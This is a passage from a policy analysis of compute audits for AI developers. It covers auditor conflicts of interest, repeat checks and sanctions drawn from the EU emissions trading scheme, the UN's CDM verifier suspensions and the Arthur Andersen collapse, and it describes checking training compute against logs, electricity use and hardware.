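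These illustrative numbers suggest that job talks can threaten a compute audit more than shares do. A rule for compute audits could reasonably let a junior team member keep some disclosed shares, but it should bar anyone who is discussing a job with the developer. Declarations would also have to state the value of a shareholding, because $5,000 of shares is a much smaller conflict than $50 million.

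The case for letting auditors keep a developer's shares would also weaken once those shares trade on a stock exchange and any limits on selling them have ended, because a former employee could then sell them before joining an audit.

### When almost everyone has a tie

In a small field, declarations can make it look as if no independent auditors exist. Suppose there are 20 people qualified to lead compute audits and six developers. Each person has a 30% chance of having a serious tie to any one developer, such as a recent job there, and the ties are independent of one another. The chance that a person has no tie to any of the six is

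0.7^6 ≈ 12%.

Only about two of the 20 experts would have nothing to declare. But for any given developer, about 14 would have no tie to it and could audit it. Rules that bar experts only from auditing developers they have ties to can therefore work even in a field where nearly everyone has worked for some developer. If many of the experts had worked for the same one or two developers, those developers would have fewer than 14 auditors to choose from.

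Counting ties to competitors too would reduce the number from 14 to about two. Bak-Coleman is right that such ties matter, and he cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, whose rules for writing medical guidelines cover relationships with companies that make competing products. But a compute auditor with a tie to a competitor would mostly be tempted to overcount, and the audited developer would have good reason to contest an inflated total with its own records. No one involved in the audit would contest a total that was too low. Disclosure may therefore be enough for a past job at a competitor, but a tie to the audited developer should usually disqualify the auditor.

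A competitor that owns or controls an auditor could learn the developer's secrets through it. For a similar reason, the EU bars verifiers from having ties to organisations that trade emission allowances. A compute rule should ban control by a competitor, but it needn't exclude an auditor just because a competitor once bought less than 1% of it.

The cardiologists' rules also include a compromise that would suit compute audits. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, an engineer who left a developer 18 months ago could explain to the audit team how the developer labels its training jobs, but someone else would decide which abandoned runs to count. The team would keep the engineer's knowledge while reducing the engineer's influence over the total. This would be hard if nobody else on the team understood the logs,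 so the person who decides would need enough technical skill to disagree with the engineer.

### Who decides what happens next

Who decides whether a declared tie excludes an auditor may matter more than the wording of the form. Under AEF-1, the evaluator discloses the tie and leaves readers to judge it. METR applies its reasonable-outsider test to its own staff. A firm that judges its own auditors' ties has a reason to decide that a tie is harmless if it wants the work or has nobody else to send.

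The developer would be a worse judge of declared conflicts than the regulator. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside research teams and can choose which employees they speak to. A developer with this power could reject a sceptical former employee over a conflict of interest and accept a friendly one with the same tie. Developers have good reasons to check people who will see their secrets, but they could raise security objections with the regulator, which would make the decision.

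For compute audits, each team member could send the regulator a declaration before the audit starts and update it when anything changes. The regulator would automatically bar some people, including anyone who had worked on the developer's compute count, had left the developer within the past year or was discussing a job there, and any lead auditor who owned shares in it. If someone declared an older job, a family tie or a small shareholding, the regulator could let them work without deciding whether it was a conflict, or exclude them if it could find a replacement. Auditors could declare ties from the past four years, as *PNAS* authors do, though only the most recent would lead to automatic exclusion.

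When the regulator had to accept an auditor with a known conflict, it could publish its decision without naming the person, describe the kind of conflict and explain why it found no replacement. If it had to do this for the same developer every year, lawmakers would know that the rules were excluding more auditors than the market could replace.

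## Repeat checks and sanctions when auditors are hard to replace

A regulator that has to accept an auditor with a known conflict of interest can ask someone else to check the auditor's work, and it can punish the auditor if the work is bad. The EU ETS does both. But repeat checks need more qualified people, and suspending an auditor reduces the number available.

### Three checks on every verifier

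The verifier first checks its own work. Under Article 25 of the European Commission's verification regulation, an independent reviewer examines the whole verification and judges whether the auditors took enough care and whether their evidence supports the opinion. If the report changes after the review, the reviewer must review the changes too. Article 39 requires the reviewer to be able to challenge missing or contradictory information. For example, a reviewer who noticed a three-week gap in a plant's meter readings would have to ask the lead auditor about it.

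The reviewer must be as qualified as a lead auditor, and the verifier can't outsource the review, so each review takes time from someone who could be leading an audit.

The accreditation body makes the second check. Each year its assessors visit the verifier's offices, read a sample of its files and watch some of its staff at work. They can also make an extra assessment at any time. The assessors don't have to be verifiers. One of them must understand the monitoring rules, but they may rely on someone else's auditing experience and can bring in technical experts. A body accrediting compute auditors could probably manage with a few permanent staff and hire a university engineer for a week or two.

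The third check is the competent authority's own review of reports and, if it asks for them, the verifier's working papers. Once a year the authority tells the accreditation body what it found. Evidence that a verifier broke the rules counts as a formal complaint, and the accreditation body has three months to act on it.

| Check | Who does it | What they examine | Use of scarce auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
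| Independent review | A second qualified person in the verifier | The whole file, before the report goes out | Always |
| Surveillance | The accreditation body's assessors | A sample of files, and staff at work | For technical advice only |
| Authority's review | Public officials | The emissions report and sometimes the working papers | None, if the officials have the skills |

Surveillance of compute auditors would be more thorough because they would have few clients. Assessors who read ten files at a verifier with 93 clients see about a tenth of its work, but they could read every file at a compute auditor with two clients.

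All three checks mainly examine the verifier's work, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to repeat the verifier's tests. If a developer hid a training run and the auditor's file was otherwise in order, a reviewer or assessor could easily approve the file. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the backchecks found the false reports because they took their own measurements.

### Whether the regulator would really suspend an auditor

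Under Article 54, an accreditation body must suspend a verifier, or narrow its licence, after a serious breach or repeated failures. It must withdraw the licence if the verifier deliberately gave false information, if the verifier doesn't fix the problems that led to a suspension, or if a court convicts one of its senior managers or verification staff of fraud. The decision takes effect as soon as the verifier receives it, though the verifier can appeal.

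A suspension also hurts the verifier's clients. A verifier must hold its accreditation on the day it issues a report, so one that loses it in early March can't sign off on the audits it has nearly finished. Its clients have until 31 March to find another verifier, which must visit each site because it has never worked there. The regulation makes no special arrangement for them. Still, if an average verifier with 93 installations lost its accreditation, the 93 other verifiers would each need to take on only one more client.

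Compute auditors would be much harder to replace. In the earlier example where developers A and B could use only auditor Z, the regulator could suspend W, X or Y and still find everyone an auditor. If it suspended Z, the only auditor that never sold advice to A or B, neither developer would have one.

A regulator could test this in advance by removing each auditor in turn and checking whether Hall's condition still holds. If nobody had any conflicts, the four auditors would have eight places, so the regulator could suspend any one of them and still have six for five developers. Suspending two would leave only four.

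Auditors can do the same calculation. In the earlier model, hiding a problem saved an auditor $1.2 million on average, while a 20% chance of discovery and a $10 million loss made a false report cost $2 million. That assumes that the regulator always punishes what it discovers. If it does so with probability s, hiding the problem pays when

q × V > r × s × L.

With these numbers, the threat stops working once s falls below 60%. Z might reasonably think the chance was lower than that.

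### When the UN suspended its largest verifiers

The UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) shows what happens when a regulator suspends a verifier that handles much of a market. Under the programme, wind farms and other projects in developing countries earned carbon credits for cutting emissions. Project developers hired and paid private verifiers, who checked that a project qualified and later that it had cut emissions as claimed.

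On 28 November 2008 the CDM's Executive Board suspended the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas (DNV) after a spot check at its headquarters. The Board found problems with DNV's internal audits, and one staff member was verifying projects without the proper qualifications, according to a Nature News report copied in Opinion Dominion's *Offset disarray* (2008). DNV was checking about half of the projects that applied to join the CDM, according to *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*, a post by International Rivers, a campaign group that had long criticised the firm.

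The Board suspended SGS UK in September 2009. In March 2010 it suspended TÜV SÜD and refused to renew the accreditation of KEMCO, a Korean verifier, according to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*.

TÜV SÜD's case is the closest to the problem that Article 43 tries to prevent. According to the CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension*, assessors examined projects the firm had withdrawn. The firm had approved some of them despite doubting that they were "additional", meaning that they needed money from carbon credits to go ahead. The Board doubted that the firm could give opinions free from "undue pressure", and objected that TÜV SÜD considered three months' experience in a technical area enough to qualify its staff.

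The suspensions were fairly short. SGS returned after about three months, when the Board ended its suspension at a meeting that closed on 4 December 2009 (IISD (2009)). DNV had returned by March 2010. TÜV SÜD had six months to correct its faults or lose its accreditation.

During its suspension, TÜV SÜD could keep working under its existing contracts but couldn't submit new requests to register projects or issue credits. A client whose audit was almost finished had to wait or start again with another firm. The suspension probably affected the wider market less. Alessandro Vitelli, an analyst at IDEAcarbon, told Eco-Business that the UN already had such a backlog that credits from other projects would replace TÜV SÜD's. Other projects can keep a carbon market supplied, but an audit of one AI developer can't replace an audit of another.

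At the end of 2008, some industrial sectors had three or fewer accredited verifiers, according to the *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) of the UN's CDM Accreditation Panel. The panel says this shortage caused significant delays and could have led project developers to break their contracts. The Board then accredited several more firms, bringing the total to 27 by September 2009. The panel concluded that developers would still have enough choice if the Board suspended one or two.

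The panel also asked why more firms from developing countries didn't apply, and found that accreditation fees were small compared with the cost of meeting the standards. It advised against setting lower standards for these firms and recommended clearer guidance, online training and cheaper assessments. A compute regulator would probably also attract more auditors by publishing worked examples and training people than by waiving its fees.

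These cases show that a regulator can suspend even its largest verifier, but it is less clear whether suspensions improved the verifiers' work. Schneider and Mohr's *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*, a report for the environmental group WWF, studied 915 projects that verifiers had approved. The Board registered 36% of them automatically, down from 41% in the previous year's rating, and rejected 7%, up from 6%. The Board may have become stricter, which would make the verifiers look worse even if their work hadn't changed. SGS's score rose and DNV's fell, but both scores covered projects from before and after the suspensions.

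Schneider and Mohr found three recurring causes of the suspensions. Staff lacked the necessary skills, firms didn't follow their own procedures for internal reviews or audits, and there was no evidence that an independent technical review had taken place. The last problem could also arise with the EU's independent reviewer, because a firm short of qualified people may be tempted to sign the review without doing it.

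### Penalties short of suspension

A regulator with few auditors needs penalties that don't leave a developer unaudited. Article 54 only lets accreditation bodies suspend a licence, withdraw it or reduce its scope. Schneider and Mohr proposed a longer list for the CDM, including fines, compulsory training, audits guided by the accreditation team and suspensions limited to one sector. Verifiers might also have to replace credits that shouldn't exist. Schneider and Mohr wanted some penalties to apply automatically once a verifier's error rate passed a set level, which would leave the Board less room to spare a firm it needed.

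A regulator can base sanctions on error rates when a verifier has hundreds of projects, but a compute auditor with two clients might make one serious mistake in ten years. The regulator would have to penalize particular acts instead, such as approving a total without reconciling it with the chip inventory.

The regulator could also punish the responsible auditor instead of the firm. If Z's lead auditor had knowingly accepted a false list of training runs, the regulator could bar that person and keep Z's other staff working under a public official's supervision. It could also stop Z from taking new clients until its work improved, and make it repay its fee. These penalties are smaller than a $10 million loss, but an auditor is more likely to expect the regulator to impose them. In the model, a $6 million penalty that the regulator always imposes has the same effect as a $10 million penalty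 that it imposes 60% of the time.

### After Arthur Andersen

The US lost one of its largest audit firms in 2002, when Arthur Andersen dissolved after the Enron scandal. The GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by Congress's audit agency, found that the four remaining large firms audited over 78% of US public companies, and that these clients made 99% of all public companies' sales. Smaller firms faced significant barriers to entering the market for large clients.

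Independence rules made the problem worse. For a supplementary report, GAO (2003) surveyed a random sample of 250 large companies, and some worried that the rules would leave them few alternatives if they changed auditor. If one of the four firms audits a bank and two others sell it services that the rules forbid its auditor to provide, the bank can switch only to the fourth.

GAO returned to the subject five years later and surveyed 600 companies, according to Treasury & Risk's *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (2008). Of the large companies, 82% said they had at most three auditors to choose from, and about 60% thought there was too little competition. Most small companies were satisfied. Audit fees had risen considerably, but GAO attributed this to new rules and higher staff costs, not to the small number of audit firms.

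GAO's results are partly reassuring, because large companies still got their audits. But six years after Andersen's collapse, the same four firms still dominated, which suggests that the market is slow to replace a lost firm. GAO asked companies about several ways to help new firms enter, including a cap on auditors' legal liability and a federal office that would share technical expertise, and none had wide support. If a regulator closed one of four compute auditors, it shouldn't expect a replacement within a year or two.

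### Which records a second auditor could recount

Rechecking an audit costs less when the evidence still exists. The engineers in Gujarat had to measure again quickly because a chimney's emissions change from day to day. An emissions verifier can recheck fuel invoices years later, but not the gas itself. A training run leaves several records of the same work, held by different organisations.

| Record | Who else holds a copy | What it shows | What it can't show |
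|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Usually nobody | Which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long | Jobs that someone deleted |
| Chip inventory | The chip's seller, through its sales records | The most compute the developer could have used | What the chips were doing |
| Power records | The electricity supplier | Roughly how hard the whole site worked | Whether the work was training |
| Cloud bills | The company that rents out the chips | Chip-hours rented | Chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere |

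Job logs are the most detailed records and the easiest to change. The other records are less detailed, but outside companies also hold copies, so a developer would need an outside company's help to falsify both copies. A second auditor could start with the outside copies and ask the developer to explain any difference from its own.

This only works if the records survive, so a compute rule would need to say how long developers must keep them. It could also require developers to send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which is a short code that is calculated from the logs and changes if anyone alters them. The code wouldn't reveal anything about the training run. If an auditor later asked for the logs, the regulator could recalculate the code to check whether they had changed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests starting with tamper-resistant audit trails like these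 and developers' own reports, because more advanced hardware will take years.

A fingerprint can't show that a log was complete when the developer made it. If an engineer excluded a cluster from the logging system on the first day, every fingerprint would match, but the cluster's work would still be missing from the log.

### Checking the example run against its electricity

In the earlier example, 100,000 chips ran for 90 days at 35% utilisation and performed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip drew an average of 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site drew 125 megawatts and used 270 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days.

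A second auditor could recalculate the compute without using the developer's figures for utilisation or time.

1. The electricity supplier confirms that the site used 270 gigawatt-hours, which is 9.72 × 10^14 joules.
2. The auditor has the developer run the same training code on a small part of the cluster for a few hours. The auditor calculates the operations from the model's size and the number of tokens processed, and reads the electricity meter. Suppose the result is 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.
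3. Multiplying the two gives 9.72 × 10^14 × 2.8 × 10^11 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the developer had reported only 1.4 × 10^26 because it left out 45 days of discarded runs, its total would account for about half of the electricity. The developer would have to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time, which makes discarded runs hard to hide.

The method has weaknesses. Chips that serve customers also use electricity, so the auditor needs to subtract their share. A site that generates its own power has no supplier to ask. The developer could also deliberately slow the sample run, which would lower the FLOP per joule and therefore the estimated total. To prevent this, the auditor should choose which part of the training to repeat and compare its speed with the logs.

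Suppose the true figure could be 20% above or below the estimate from electricity use. An estimate above 1.25 × 10^26 would then show that the model was over the 10^26 threshold, since 80% of it is still more than 10^26. An estimate below 0.83 × 10^26 would show that the model was under. For anything in between, the auditor would have to go back to the logs. The check would catch a missing cluster but couldn't settle a small dispute near the threshold.

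### Hardware that could replace some of the auditors

Hardware-based checks are attractive in a small market because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, they don't depend on how many cases an auditor can handle. Experts would still have to inspect the devices for hidden flaws, but they could do that once for each design instead of once a year for each developer.

The board describes three kinds, at different stages:

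- **Confidential computing** is already a feature of the newest chips. Two parties agree on a program and run it on data that neither shows the other, and they learn only the result. The board's example is a test of a model, but a similar program could read a developer's job logs and give the auditor only the total FLOP. The board warns that this is unlikely to withstand every attack by a government.
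- **Add-on devices** could measure the power that chips use and the data that they exchange, and show whether anyone had interfered with the measurements. They couldn't show what the chips were calculating. They would make the electricity check above more reliable, and the data traffic might help an auditor to distinguish training from work for customers.
- **Verification built into future chips** could in principle prove any property of a calculation, including its total FLOP, without revealing anything else. The board expects that it would take a few years to develop and to install in enough of the world's computing hardware.

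A domestic regulator can enter the building and fine a developer that breaks a seal, so it doesn't need hardware good enough to satisfy rival governments. It could start with the add-on meters. But the metered total would omit any training the developer moved to chips without meters, so an auditor would still have to check the meters against the chip inventory.

### Three ways to repeat the check

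One round of compute audits for five developers takes 20 people, at the earlier estimate of $8 million a year. A government could add a second check in three ways. The table covers the case where a public body rechecks two of the five developers each year, chosen at random, and a recount from existing records takes half as many people as the original audit.

| Method | Extra people | Extra cost a year | Where the people come from |
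|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms audit every developer in parallel | 20 | $8 million | Private auditors without conflicts |
| A public body re-audits two developers | 4 | $1.6 million | Government staff |
| A public body publishes the counting method | 3 at first, then 1 | $1.2 million, then $0.4 million | Government staff and outside researchers |

Parallel audits need the most auditors. Five developers would need ten audits, and the four auditors in the example can do only eight, even before conflicts of interest are considered. The second audit may also catch fewer errors than expected. If each auditor misses 20% of errors independently of the other, both miss only 4%. But auditors in a small field often learn the same methods from the same people, so they may miss the same errors. If the second auditor misses half of the errors that got past the first, both miss 10%. The second firm may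 also hope to win the developer as its own client.

Random re-audits avoid most of this because public engineers have no next contract to protect, though some would come from the same field. If they recheck two in five developers each year, the chance that any one developer goes five years without a recheck is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If a re-audit finds 80% of false reports, an auditor that files one faces a 32% chance of discovery, compared with 20% in the earlier model. If the regulator punished every false report it found, the average cost of filing one would rise to $3.2 million. The threat would still deter auditors if the regulator punished only four in ten. The public body would need only four engineers, though they would have to be skilled enough to challenge the developers.

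Publishing the counting method costs the least and lets any researcher point out a loophole, such as a rule that ignores reinforcement learning. But it can't expose a false log, because outsiders would see how a developer was supposed to count but not the records it counted.

A regulator could also reserve parallel audits for models whose totals fall between 0.83 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, where the electricity check is inconclusive. If one model a year fell in that range, the parallel audit would take four people instead of 20, and the regulator would need to find only one more firm without a conflict of interest.
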